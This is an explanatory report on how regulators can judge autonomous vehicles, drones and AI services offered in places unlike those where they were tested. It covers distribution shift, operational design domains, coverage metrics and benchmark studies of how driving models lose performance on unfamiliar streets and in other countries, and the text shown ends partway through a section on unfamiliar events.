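# Deploying autonomous vehicles, drones and AI services in places they were not tested for

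## What changes when an autonomous system moves to a new place

An autonomous system is a machine or program that does a job without a person directing each step. The term covers self-driving cars and trucks, drones that deliver parcels and medical supplies, and AI services such as chatbots and software that reads X-rays. Companies mostly build and test these systems where people, data and networks are dense, in cities like Phoenix and Shenzhen or in large teaching hospitals. They then offer some of them in rural areas, poorly connected regions and small countries, where someone at a transport agency or health ministry has to decide whether the system is safe to use. A good record elsewhere is some evidence that it is safe, but the strength of that evidence depends on which differences between the two places affect the system, and many obvious differences don't.

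### The working vocabulary

Most of the terms come from road vehicles. An *automated driving system* is hardware and software that does the whole driving task within stated conditions, with no human supervising. Waymo's robotaxis, which carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, are an example. *Driver assistance* steers, brakes and accelerates while a human supervises and stays responsible, as when a car holds its lane and its distance on a motorway while the driver watches the road. On the scale of the engineering society SAE International, which runs from Level 0 to Level 5, driver assistance in this sense is Level 2 and most commercial driverless services are Level 4. Official documents don't always distinguish automated driving from driver assistance. *State of U.S. Automated Vehicle Policy* (Buckley, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review for Washington DC's transport department,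 also uses "automated driving system" for systems that do only part of the driving. An official reading an application should therefore check who has to watch the road, whatever the system is called.

The *operational design domain* is the set of stated conditions, such as roads, speeds, weather and connectivity, that a system was designed for. It can grow or shrink. In November 2025, Waymo began offering the public rides on freeways, which were an on-ramp away from streets its cars already drove every day. It stopped freeway rides in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones, filed a software recall covering 3,871 vehicles, and resumed the rides in late July. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, and a day later another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. California's Department of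 Motor Vehicles then barred the company from every freeway in the state, as Popa (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*. Waymo also paused freeway rides in its other markets, but continued to provide more than half a million trips a week on surface streets.

*Validation* means gathering evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. The Californian order, for example, stands until Waymo shows that its cars detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. *Local validation* is validation with data, tests or trials from the place where people will use the system. Before a planned launch in Germany, Waymo prepared to map the streets of its chosen city and to test there with specialist drivers at the wheel, according to AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026).

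A *fallback* is what a system does when it cannot continue. A delivery drone may land, and a robotaxi in dense fog may pull over. Whether the fallback is safe depends on the place, because a car needs space to pull over. The University of Minnesota's *Seeking solutions to the unique challenges of AVs on rural roads* points out that low-volume country roads are often narrow, with trees and other objects close to the edge. A car that stops on such a road may still be in the traffic lane.

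*Remote assistance* is help that a person outside the vehicle gives over a data link. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports, from the state regulator's figures, that Waymo's cars in California stopped for remote assistance 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, about 4 times per 100 rides. That is roughly one stop every 200 miles. A car without a signal can't get this help and has only its fallback.

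*Type approval* is a certificate from an authority, issued before sale, that a vehicle or component meets the rules. Germany's motor vehicle authority issued one to Mercedes-Benz in 2021 for a system that drives in slow motorway traffic. *Recognition* is one country's decision to accept another's approval, as New Zealand does when it admits cars based on European approvals.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

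A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data used to train or test a system and the data it receives in use. There are three kinds, which need different remedies.

Sometimes the inputs change but the correct behaviour does not, which machine-learning researchers call covariate shift. A camera that finds the lane by its painted lines on asphalt has no lines to follow on gravel, where the edge of the road also blends into the verge. After snow, there may be no visible edge at all. The vehicle must still stay on the road and keep clear of other traffic, but without the visual cues it used before. Driver assistance is vulnerable to this because, as the University of Minnesota notes, it works from camera images and so depends on markings and signs.

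In other cases the inputs are familiar but their frequencies change, which is called label shift or prior shift. Suppose, for illustration, that a car fails to brake for one in every thousand large animals it meets. In a city where it meets ten per million miles, it fails once every hundred million miles, and a test programme would probably never see a failure. On roads through cattle or moose country, where it meets a thousand per million miles, the same car fails once every million miles. An average safety record can therefore mislead even when every test behind it was conducted honestly.

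The hardest kind of change to detect from test data is what researchers call concept shift, where the correct response to the same input changes. A car approaching head-on along the right-hand side of the road is ordinary oncoming traffic in Japan, where people drive on the left, but in France it is a wrong-way driver in your lane. The images can be nearly identical even though the correct actions are opposite, so training on more French data would only reinforce the wrong response for Japan.

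If familiar situations become more or less common in the new place, a regulator can often estimate the effect on paper from the failure rate per encounter and a local count of encounters. If the system meets something new, such as a surface it has never driven on, it needs new tests because no failure rate exists yet. If the correct response to a situation is different, developers need to change the system, but first someone who knows the local rule well has to notice that the system's response is wrong.

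The three kinds of change can occur together. In a rural trial by the University of Iowa, the test vehicle slowed for harmless dust clouds, and on narrow gravel roads it kept to the right-hand lane where local drivers take the middle. On the same road, the dust changed the input and the narrow width changed the correct response. A symptom-checking chatbot built for Chicago could encounter all three changes in a district of rural Mozambique. Patients there may describe their illness in a language it handles badly, they are far likelier to have malaria, and the chatbot may recommend a test that the nearest clinic doesn't stock.

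### Where these systems run at the end of 2026

Robotaxis are a big-city service. Waymo operates around 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in 15 US metropolitan areas, according to *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026). The cars are heavily concentrated in some of those areas. In September, Bloomberg estimated that San Francisco had more than 1,200 and Los Angeles more than 900, while Dallas had about 100 and San Antonio a few dozen, as reported in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026). Baidu's Apollo Go had reached 30 cities by October, including Shenzhen, Dubai, London and Hong Kong, though some were for testing only. It drove about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the third quarter, according to *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026).

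Waymo's plans for expanding abroad include Canada, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, England, France, Germany, Spain, Switzerland and the Netherlands. All of them are rich, but Singapore and Switzerland are also small, which suggests that a small country with dense, wealthy cities is less likely to be overlooked than a large, poor, thinly settled one.

Delivery drones operate mainly in suburbs and in places that are hard to reach by road. Wing, Alphabet's drone company, had passed one million home deliveries by July 2026 (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). Wing and Walmart are extending their service to nearly 20 US markets (UAS Magazine, *Wing and Walmart name seven new markets for drone delivery service*). Zipline began in 2016 by flying blood to hospitals in rural Rwanda and only later expanded to American suburbs. It had made 2.5 million deliveries by July 2026 (Popa, 2026, *Zipline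 is launching healthcare drone delivery with Cleveland Clinic*). The latest $1.5 billion it raised appears to be largely for growth in the United States (The STAT Trade Times, 2026, *Zipline raises $1.5bn to expand US drone delivery network*).

AI services have few geographic limits. A person with a phone signal can generally use a chatbot, even if its developer has never tested it on anyone nearby. Google's Gemini app alone had 950 million monthly users in July, according to Pichai.

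### Why coverage is uneven

The difference between a chatbot and a robotaxi lies mostly in what it costs to open one more area. Before its first paid trip in a new city, a robotaxi company has to map the streets, rent and equip a depot where it can charge, clean and repair cars, test locally, and arrange support on the ground, including for police and fire crews who will meet the cars. It pays for nearly all of this whether ten people ride or ten million. A rough formula for the cost of a trip is

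cost per trip = F / N + c × m

where F is the yearly fixed cost of the area, N the number of trips in the year, c the cost of driving one mile, and m the miles driven per trip, empty ones included. Take an invented F of $5 million. In a city with two million trips a year it adds $2.50 to each trip. In a rural county with 20,000 trips it adds $250.

Rural service also requires more driving per ride. *Autonomous Vehicle Policies Must Be Flexible to Support Deployment in Rural Regions* (Dowds, Sullivan and colleagues, 2021) lists the reasons: fewer users, longer distances, more vehicles needed per user, and longer empty runs between passengers. Empty running is expensive even in cities. According to Hubbard, 47.9 percent of Waymo's miles in California in the third quarter had no rider aboard, and the company drove about eight miles for each ride, though the average passenger travelled only 4.25.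 If a rural passenger travelled 20 miles and the vehicle drove an equal distance empty, each ride would take 40 miles of driving. The need for remote assistance would also grow, because in the Californian data it rises with miles driven, not with the number of rides. At the same rate per mile, there would be about 20 stops per 100 rides instead of 4, and the rate on country roads could easily be higher.

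Companies therefore tend to expand outward from their existing depots. In October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles of coverage within a week, all in areas where it already operated (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

The formula also covers the remote places that got autonomous machines before the cities did. Rio Tinto began running driverless haul trucks in 2008 at its iron ore mines in the Pilbara, a sparsely populated part of Western Australia. Satellite guidance has steered farmers' tractors for more than twenty years, mostly with someone still in the seat. Automated freight is under way in Texas, Arizona and Arkansas, according to Buckley and colleagues. The formula depends on N, the number of paying trips over each mapped mile, and population density is only a stand-in for that. A haul truck drives the same few roads day and night,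 and a freight truck the same highway, so N is large although hardly anyone lives nearby. A mine's operator can also keep pedestrians out, fit every other vehicle with a transmitter and regrade a road that gives trouble, all of which makes testing cheaper.

Zipline was able to start early in Rwanda for related reasons. Its fixed-wing aircraft serve hospitals up to about 80 kilometres from a base, so one base can cover some 20,000 square kilometres, more than twenty times Waymo's San Francisco service area in the September estimates. The government paid for the flights, which carried blood.

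Autonomous trucks' safety record in a mine does not show how safe they would be on a public road. Mines could adopt the trucks early because they control access to their sites, but that control also kept out most of what the trucks would face on a public road.

Dowds and colleagues conclude from the economics that rules discouraging private ownership of self-driving cars, in favour of shared fleets, could hold back rural areas in particular. A privately owned car needs no depot and makes no empty trips to find its next customer. It would still need maps, validation and a fallback that works on the owner's road, so private ownership removes only part of F.

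### Absence and mismatch

Uneven coverage leads to two harms: *absence*, when a system is never deployed where it would save lives, and *mismatch*, when a system is deployed but nobody has checked it for local conditions.

Road deaths give some idea of what rural areas might lose if autonomous vehicles are not deployed there. Rural areas account for 41 percent of US road deaths and 21 percent of the population, according to *Rural/Urban Traffic Fatalities* (2026), a fact sheet from the US road-safety agency, NHTSA, with data for 2024. Many documents still give the older figures of about half of deaths and 19 percent of the population. The rural share of deaths fell mainly because urban deaths rose by 30 percent between 2015 and 2024. Rural deaths fell by 9.6 percent over the same period, from 17,715 to 16,006.

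Deaths per resident are also an imperfect measure, because NHTSA sorts deaths by where the crash happened and many people who die on country roads live in town. Deaths per mile driven are a fairer comparison. Rural roads carry 31 percent of the miles and have 1.56 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, against 1.01 in urban areas. Had the rural rate matched the urban rate, about 5,600 fewer people would have died in 2024, though this is not a forecast of what automation would achieve.

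The kinds of crashes on rural roads suggest that automation could prevent many deaths by keeping vehicles in their lanes and taking over from drunk drivers. In 63 percent of rural deaths a vehicle had left its lane or the road, compared with 36 percent of urban ones, and 30 percent of rural deaths involved a drunk driver. But current driver assistance relies on painted lines to stay in lane, and quieter rural roads often have none. So the potential benefit is large in some of the places where evidence from cities is least useful for judging whether the system would work.

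The more likely harm depends on how a product spreads. A robotaxi service reaches a county only if a company decides to spend F there, so the usual outcome is absence. A chatbot is available in the county on the day of its release, and driver assistance arrives when someone buys a car in the city and drives it home. Nobody has to make a local decision before people start using these products, so mismatch is the more likely harm. A health ministry that waits for a chatbot's developer to apply for permission may find that its nurses have been asking the chatbot for advice for a year.

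Local validation helps fix mismatches between a system and a new place, but it adds a fixed cost that can keep the system from being deployed there at all. Recovering the cost of a $100,000 test programme over one year adds five cents to each trip in a city with two million trips a year, and five dollars in a county with 20,000. Using evidence from a similar place costs much less, provided the two places are similar in the ways that matter to the system.

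## Comparing the new place with the places where the system was tested

A regulator needs two written descriptions, rather than a general impression, to judge whether a test city is similar enough to the roads at home. One describes the conditions the developer designed for, and the other describes local road conditions under the same headings.

For road vehicles, the standard ISO 34503, from the international standards body ISO (2023), already provides headings for describing an operational design domain, which the developer writes. It uses a second term, *target operational domain*, for the conditions in the place where the system will run. ISO recommends comparing the design domain with local requirements before deployment, but accepts that in practice no design domain will cover everything that happens in the target domain.

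Developers want to specify the design domain themselves. AVSC, an industry consortium, holds that a design domain "does not lend itself to external specification" apart from legal limits, because it depends on the product's technology and business model. But a regulator knows the local roads better than a developer on another continent, and can write the description of those roads for the comparison.

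### Describing the conditions

BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025), also called PAS 1883, is a free British guide to applying the ISO standard, which itself costs 159 Swiss francs. The guide replaced Khastgir's *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020), an earlier PAS 1883 that BSI withdrew in March 2025. The earlier version contributed to the ISO standard, and its full list of conditions still shows how detailed a description can be.

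The description has three headings. Scenery covers fixed features, such as road types, surfaces, junctions and signs. Environmental conditions are weather, dust, light and connectivity. Dynamic elements are whatever moves, including other traffic, pedestrians, animals and the vehicle itself. Many entries have units, such as millimetres per hour for rain and metres per second for wind. The sample description for a trial in a London park allowed rain up to 10 mm/h and wind up to 15 m/s, but no loose surfaces or potholes.

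The detail is uneven, and many rural regulators will find the least where they need the most. Roundabouts come in five types, each with or without signals, while gravel, earth and sand share the single entry "loose". "Animals" is also one entry, covering both a dog on the verge and forty cattle lying on the road. "Special vehicles" are ambulances and police cars, and ox carts have no entry. Flooding and snow are listed as road surface conditions. There are no entries for informal traffic rules or for roads that exist for only part of the year, such as dry riverbeds and frozen lakes.

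*How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events* (Koopman and Fratrik, 2019) fills some of these gaps. It lists road users such as farm equipment, draft animals and funeral processions, and events such as herds and common kinds of rule-breaking. One example is the "Pittsburgh Left", in which the first driver at a red light turns left across the oncoming traffic as soon as the light turns green. Koopman and Fratrik warn that no such list is likely to be complete. Users may add entries to PAS 1883, so a missing entry is easy to add once somebody local has thought of it.

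### Making the comparison

The regulator starts with a list of local conditions and an estimate of how often a vehicle meets each. *The State of Modeling, Simulation, and Data Utilization within Industry* (2019) reports that to describe a new area, Uber had people drive through it, tagged the camera and laser footage, and built tests from it. A small country can do something similar with dashboard cameras. Ten post vans that each drive 100 km a day cover 20,000 km in 20 working days. If livestock is on the road 12 times per 1,000 km, the vans will film it about 240 times. But a dry-season survey will find no floods, so the regulator also needs to check road-closure logs and rainfall records and talk to bus drivers.

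The next step is to ask the developer how often its system has met each condition, because total mileage doesn't show this. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) notes that randomly chosen routes are unlikely to cover roundabouts adequately, and the same must be true of anything else that is rare on the test roads.

De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, offer a way to count. They pair each type of traffic event, such as another car cutting in, with each condition, and choose a number n of examples that every pair should have. Then

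coverage = sum of min(n, examples found) over all pairs / (n × number of pairs)

The minimum stops a common pair from making up for a missing one. With n = 10 and two pairs, 5,000 examples of one and none of the other give a coverage of 50 percent. A test of the measure on drone footage of German motorways, with 10 types of event and 18 conditions, found full coverage at n = 10, but the 18 conditions did not include cows. The measure counts only what is on the list, so the list has to come from the new place.

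The regulator then marks each condition as tested, partly tested or untested. "Tested" should mean that the system has met the condition many times in real traffic, at the severity found locally, and with the software version now being offered. "Partly tested" covers conditions that the system has met only in a milder form, on a test track, in simulation or with older software. Everything else is "untested", including any condition for which the developer gives no number.

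Finally, the regulator ranks the gaps by frequency times severity, where severity is the expected harm if the system makes a mistake. A severity scale of 1 to 4 would count a death as only four times as bad as a delay. Weights of 1 for a delay, 10 for damage, 100 for an injury and 1,000 for a probable death are still crude, but they keep rare and deadly conditions from ending up at the bottom of the ranking.

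The headings in ISO 34503 are for road vehicles, but a health ministry can use the same columns for a chatbot, with languages, diseases and clinic equipment in the rows.

### What to request, and what companies withhold

A useful request is short enough for a developer to answer for a small market:

- the full design domain, including exclusions and limits that apply only in combination
- the number of encounters with each local condition, split into public roads, test tracks and simulation
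- failures in those encounters, including the times a safety driver took over
- how the system detects that it is leaving its domain, and what it does then
- any changes the developer plans to make before a local launch

Much of the first item should already exist. In June 2026 the UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving, as reported in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The draft required manufacturers to describe geographic limits, road types and conditions, weather, lighting and other road users, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Approval under these rules doesn't guarantee the other items. Session notes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* describe the rules as relying more on the manufacturer's safety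 argument and on monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, so an approved system may never have been tested for a particular local condition.

Companies readily publish total miles and crash rates but tend to withhold counts by condition, failure rates, simulation results and known weaknesses. In 2022 Waymo sued California's Department of Motor Vehicles to keep parts of its permit application from the public, including limits on how its cars handled San Francisco's tunnels, tight curves and steep hills, and won a preliminary injunction. The department had already seen the material. A regulator elsewhere may learn more by offering confidentiality than by demanding a public report. A small country has little leverage either way because the developer can go somewhere else, so it makes sense to ask first about the ten or so conditions that matter most.

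### An invented island

This example uses an imaginary island state of 400,000 people. They drive on the left, 60 percent of the roads are unsealed, tropical storms flood low-lying roads within minutes, and mobile coverage is patchy. A company offers a robotaxi that it has tested in a dry city with a grid of wide streets, where people drive on the right. The figures in the table are made up.

| Condition on the island | Times met per 1,000 km | Developer's test exposure | Mark | Severity | Frequency × severity |
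|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning across oncoming traffic while driving on the left | 400 | None on the left | Untested | 100 | 40,000 |
| Meeting a vehicle on an unsealed road without lanes | 150 | 1,200 km of smooth gravel, no oncoming traffic | Partly tested | 100 | 15,000 |
| Pickup with passengers standing in the back | 25 | None | Untested | 100 | 2,500 |
| Cattle or goats on the road | 12 | 40 single animals, no herds | Partly tested | 100 | 1,200 |
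| Water flowing over the road | 0.5 | None | Untested | 1,000 | 500 |
| Rain above 50 mm/h | 3 | 90 hours of "heavy rain", none above 12 mm/h | Untested | 100 | 300 |
| No mobile signal for more than a minute | 20 | 200 dropouts in simulation | Partly tested | 10 | 200 |
| Traffic lights | 40 | 6 million passes | Tested | – | – |

The top gap is a concept shift, so the developer has to adapt the system before local tests are worth running.

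If any one count were off by a factor of two, the first four gaps would stay in the same order, but the last three could change places. Flooding should rank higher than its score suggests, because the score is a yearly average and one storm can flood every low road on the same afternoon, exposing the whole fleet to an untested condition at once. The scores also leave out how likely the system is to fail, which can be determined only by measuring its performance.

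### Same label, different conditions

Khastgir's bands class anything from 7.6 to 50 mm/h as heavy rain, so a wet afternoon at 12 mm/h and a downpour at 45 mm/h fall in the same band. A hurried official could easily have filled in the row for rain wrongly, writing "tested" because the developer has 90 hours of heavy rain on file and the island has heavy rain too.

Averages can hide differences between the two places even when both sides use numbers. Rain that falls at 60 mm/h for ten minutes and then stops for fifty averages 10 mm/h over the hour, which is less than the developer's wettest test. Khastgir therefore requires every rainfall figure to come with the period and area it describes. The type of rain also matters, because showery convective rain can be very intense, and drop sizes and speed of onset vary between types. For a car on a low road, the depth of water may matter more than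 any of this, and a rain gauge doesn't measure it. The word "gravel" can also hide differences, because it covers both a smooth, freshly graded track and a rutted hill road after a storm.

### Combinations nobody tested

The "tested" mark for traffic lights is also less reliable than it looks. The robotaxi made all six million passes while driving on the right, so it has never been tested at traffic lights while driving on the left.

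Khastgir points out that checklists are bad at showing when one condition depends on another. For example, the 2020 PAS 1883 describes a sample system in both a table and sentences. The table lists motorways as a plain "yes", but the sentences add that the system may not use them in the rain.

Testing each condition alone doesn't show what happens when two occur together. In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) trained small neural networks to drive in a simulator and then changed up to three conditions at once. Going from day to night cut performance by 31 percent on average, and so did going from rural to urban roads. Both changes together cut it by 29 percent, slightly less than either alone, perhaps because city lights help at night. Going from summer to spring alone cut performance by 15 percent, but going from spring to summer and from day to night together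 cut it by 81 percent.

These numbers won't apply to a commercial car. Each simulated drive lasted less than seven seconds, and networks that used features from large pretrained vision models still scored 82 to 90 percent with one to three changes. But nobody could have worked out the effects of the paired changes from those of the single changes, and that finding does apply to commercial cars.

The eight conditions in the island's table make 28 pairs and 56 triples. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes a test set that includes every pair or triple of the factors that influence the system. If each of eight factors is either present or absent, there are 256 combinations, but six well-chosen ones cover all four pairings of present and absent for every two factors. Each of the six still needs many runs, and some will be impossible to arrange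 on a real road. There is also no agreed point at which coverage is enough, and *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats the question as open.

A regulator with little money can start with conditions that have a common cause. Suppose violent rain falls 1 percent of the time and the mobile signal is missing 2 percent of the time. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide 0.02 percent of the time. If the rain knocks out the signal half the time it falls, they coincide 0.5 percent of the time, or 25 times as often. On the island, a robotaxi that stops at a flooded dip is likely to call for remote assistance just when the link is down.

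### Systems offered for almost all roads

A written domain is easiest to take seriously when the machine can't leave it. A robotaxi that depends on a detailed map won't accept a trip beyond the map's edge. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes a different design, in which developers train a single neural network to drive, using recordings from large fleets. The network produces steering commands for any image it receives, even one of a herd of goats on a road missing from those recordings. A developer can therefore offer it for almost all roads without mapping them.

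*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that a trained model only approximates its written domain, so some conditions fall inside that domain but outside what the model has learned. The broader the domain, the more room there is for such gaps.

*Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) explains two ways of writing a domain used by ASAM, a standards association for the car industry. A restrictive definition excludes anything it doesn't list, while a permissive one includes it. "Almost all roads" is permissive, so it includes the island's river crossings unless the developer thought to exclude them. The regulator should therefore ask for a restrictive version.

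Developers can fairly reply that lists of conditions were never a good guide to where a system fails. According to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, networks trained on enough driving respond sensibly to construction zones and odd pedestrian behaviour that nobody programmed them for. The strong results with pretrained features in Mallak and Maalouf's simulator suggest the same. That is a good reason not to reject a system merely because its list of conditions omits gravel. It also makes test counts more important, because a regulator can no longer infer what the system can do from its design.

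A written domain still works as a legal limit if something other than the network enforces it. A simple road map can keep the car on sealed roads, and a flood warning can suspend the service. Khastgir's list requires an automated driving system to monitor the conditions of its domain and to bring the vehicle to a safe stop when necessary. For driver assistance, it recommends that drivers be unable to switch the feature on outside its domain. The island's regulator could allow sealed roads only and ask the company to show that the software won't drive on the other 60 percent. If the software can't enforce this, the limit exists only in the owner's manual and depends on each driver to obey it.

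## Measuring how much performance falls in a new place

Comparing two places on paper shows which local conditions are new to a system, but not how much worse it drives in them. Measuring that requires running the system on data from the new place and comparing the results with those from its original location. Standard benchmarks for driving software are a poor guide because many of them test a model on streets that were in its training data.

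### Testing on the training streets

Researchers often test end-to-end driving models, the single networks that turn camera images into a path, on a benchmark called NAVSIM. It uses recorded drives from Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. In each test scene the model receives the sensor data from one moment and plans the next four seconds. A simulator moves the car along that plan while everyone else repeats what they did in the recording, and then scores the plan from 0 to 100:

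score = 100 × (no at-fault collision) × (stays on the road) × (weighted average of time to collision, progress and comfort)

Because the terms multiply, a plan that leaves the road scores zero, however smooth it is. Human drivers score 94.8.

Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) found in *Don't Test Where You Trained* that 89.6 percent of NAVSIM's test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. A model could therefore score well partly by memorising the layout of particular streets. To check, they assigned each district entirely to training or to testing, which cut the overlap to 0.2 percent. All four cities still appear in both the training and test sets, so the new split tests models on new streets in familiar cities, a much milder change than a move to another country.

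Scoring each model on its own test set would have hidden most of the effect. Latent TransFuser, for example, lost only 0.3 points on the new split when scored this way. But the two test sets contain different scenes and were probably not equally hard, since a very simple model without cameras gained 2.3 points. Poh and colleagues therefore trained two copies of each model, one on each split, and tested both on the same 7,941 scenes. Neither copy had trained on those scenes, but the copy from the original split had usually trained on other drives along the same streets.

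| Model | Score, original split | Score, separate streets | Loss | Zero scores, original split | Zero scores, separate streets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.5 | 81.4 | 6.1 | 5.4% | 10.6% |
| Latent TransFuser | 81.0 | 77.2 | 3.8 | 12.1% | 15.1% |
| DrivoR | 93.2 | 89.7 | 3.4 | 2.7% | 5.5% |
| Ego-MLP (no sensors) | 64.3 | 62.8 | 1.5 | 28.4% | 30.1% |

Ego-MLP is the control because it plans only from the car's own speed and past path. It can't recognise a street, so its 1.5-point loss must come from other differences between the two training sets. Subtracting that from the losses of the models with sensors leaves roughly 2 to 4.5 points. A further check also suggests that these models do better on streets they saw in training. DiffusionDrive lost 6.9 points where a training drive from the original split had passed within 5 metres in the same direction, and 0.7 points everywhere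 else, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

The average loss looks modest because scores in most scenes hardly changed, but the share of scenes where DiffusionDrive failed completely, scoring zero, rose from about one in 19 to one in 9. A regulator should ask for that share as well as the average, though a small error can also produce a zero. On one narrow Pittsburgh road, two models scored zero because they planned a path a few decimetres too far to the left. About half of DrivoR's loss came from leaving the road by less than half a metre, while nearly half of DiffusionDrive's came from leaving it by more than that.

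The models' maps give more direct evidence of memorisation. Two of the models draw a map as they plan, and the cameras cannot see about 65 percent of the area it covers. The copy of DiffusionDrive trained on the original split drew the hidden parts about as accurately as the visible parts. The copy trained on separate streets did clearly worse on the hidden parts. In some scenes, the copies trained on the original split also drew the memorised layout even where the camera images showed a different one, which would be dangerous on a road that a storm had recently washed out.

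A robotaxi company maps its service area and drives it many times before launch, so it is fair for its cars to benefit from memorising those streets. Testing such a service on familiar streets is reasonable as long as the result is applied only to those streets. A driver-assistance system sold for almost all roads will mostly run on streets its developer never recorded, so its score on separate streets is the relevant one.

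### Leaving out a whole city

A harder test removes one city from training altogether. When Poh and colleagues removed Pittsburgh, DiffusionDrive's score there fell from 85.8 to 75.0 and Latent TransFuser's fell from 79.4 to 68.8. Both scores fell by less than a point in the other cities. The control's score fell by 3.3 points in Pittsburgh.

Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) had earlier run a similar experiment in *Driving on Memory* and found no loss. When they left Pittsburgh out of DrivoR's training data, its score there rose from 39.0 to 42.7 on the stricter scale of NAVSIM's second version. When they held out two towns in a driving simulator, the share of routes completed successfully rose from 24.1 to 27.7 percent. They concluded that memorising locations was unlikely to be the main reason for high scores.

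The two groups used different scenes, which may explain why their results disagree. The second version of NAVSIM adds a stage in which software re-renders the street from positions the recording car never occupied, where a memorised route may be of little use. The new scoring scale can't explain the disagreement, because Poh and colleagues also tested their models on that version's recorded scenes alone and found losses of 19.4 and 15.9 points. The choice of model doesn't easily explain it either. Poh and colleagues didn't repeat the Pittsburgh experiment with DrivoR, but in their test on separate streets DrivoR lost 9.1 points in the Pittsburgh scenes where a training drive had passed.

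The re-rendered scenes are the most likely remaining cause, but nobody has tested this directly yet. The Pittsburgh part of the newer benchmark is also small, with 174 recorded scenes from 19 drives. A regulator would do better to plan for a loss of around ten points in an unseen city than to assume no loss.

The main experiment of Löwens and colleagues gives a separate reason to distrust these scores. They replaced DrivoR's camera images with stored features from earlier drives at the same spot, which contain the road layout but nothing about current traffic. DrivoR still scored 91.1, compared with 93.7 with cameras. Four seconds is so short that the car's initial speed and acceleration often reveal what the human driver was about to do, and a cautious plan then avoids most trouble.

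Driving without cameras worked much less well in Bench2Drive, a simulator test in which the car starts from a standstill. The success rate fell from 30.5 percent with cameras to 9.5 percent without. Bench2Drive is a closed-loop test, which means that each action changes the model's next input. Closed-loop testing is the better choice for a local test because only it allows a small steering error to grow into a crash.

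### Crossing to another country

Early cross-border tests covered parts of the driving task. In 2020, researchers at Cornell University and elsewhere used German data to train software that locates cars in three dimensions, then tested it on American data. Much of the drop in accuracy occurred because cars are bigger in America, and correcting for average car size reversed a good deal of it. Newer tests also cover the path the software plans.

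In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained a model called SparseDrive only on drives in Boston and tested it in three districts of Singapore, where people drive on the left. The collision rate below is the percentage of planned paths that would have hit something, averaged over the next one, two and three seconds. "After" means after applying a method that adjusts the model while it drives, which the section on remedies explains.

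| District | Collision rate before | Collision rate after | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston (reference) | 0.01% | – | – |
| Holland Village | 0.51% | 0.47% | 8% |
| One-North | 0.45% | 0.25% | 45% |
| Queenstown | 0.10% | 0.06% | 44% |

The share recovered is the improvement divided by the gap between the district and Boston. In Holland Village that is (0.51 − 0.47) / (0.51 − 0.01), or 8 percent.

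The rate in Holland Village was five times the rate in Queenstown, though both are in Singapore, so testing in one local district is not enough. The fifty-fold rise from Boston to Holland Village is uncertain because Boston's rate of 0.01 percent rests on very few events. Boston's rate may also be low because the model had memorised the streets. The recordings come from nuScenes, an older dataset whose standard training and test sets also overlap heavily. When Poh and colleagues tested SparseDrive on a version of nuScenes with separate streets for training and testing, its collision rate rose from 0.08 to 0.79 percent without any change of country.

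*ScenePilot-4K* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) is the widest test by geography, using 3,847 hours of online driving video from 63 countries and regions. It tests vision-language models, which answer questions about what a video shows and what the driver should do, but don't control a car. A model trained only on Chinese video picked the right driving command 12 to 13 percent of the time in Europe, Japan and Korea, the United States and elsewhere. The same type of model, trained and tested on a mixture of countries, did so 29.5 percent of the time.

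Yet the Chinese-trained model's overall scores were slightly higher, at 67 to 70 against 65, because it described scenes well and did better on several measures of distance and path. A developer could quote only the overall score and claim that the model had lost nothing abroad. The fall in command accuracy doesn't isolate the effect of geography either, because the two models answered questions about different videos, the same weakness that hid the loss in NAVSIM. A fair comparison would have tested both on the same foreign clips. Much of the labelling was also automatic, so some answers marked wrong may have been correct.

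Most of these results come from wealthy cities with marked roads. ScenePilot-4K mainly covers developed countries and others with fairly good infrastructure, and it groups together the results for every country outside Europe, Japan, Korea and the United States, so a ministry in Kenya or Nepal can't find a figure for its own country. The India Driving Dataset has provided labelled images from Hyderabad and Bangalore since 2018, with categories that include auto-rickshaws and animals, but these images test only whether software recognises what is in them. A small drop in performance between Boston and Singapore would be little evidence of how well a system would work on a gravel road in Kenya, Nepal or India.

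### Unfamiliar events on a familiar street

A new place also brings events that the training data lacked. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) measures the effect of these events separately, using 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA, a driving simulator. The two routes in a pair have the same location and traffic and differ in only one thing, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian or a strange obstacle in place of a familiar one. Any difference in the results must then come from that change, whereas a difference between two real cities can rarely be traced to a single cause.

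Seven research models successfully completed 22.8 percent fewer routes, on average, after the change. A rule-based driver with full access to the simulator's data completed only 1.8 percent fewer, so the altered routes were solvable.

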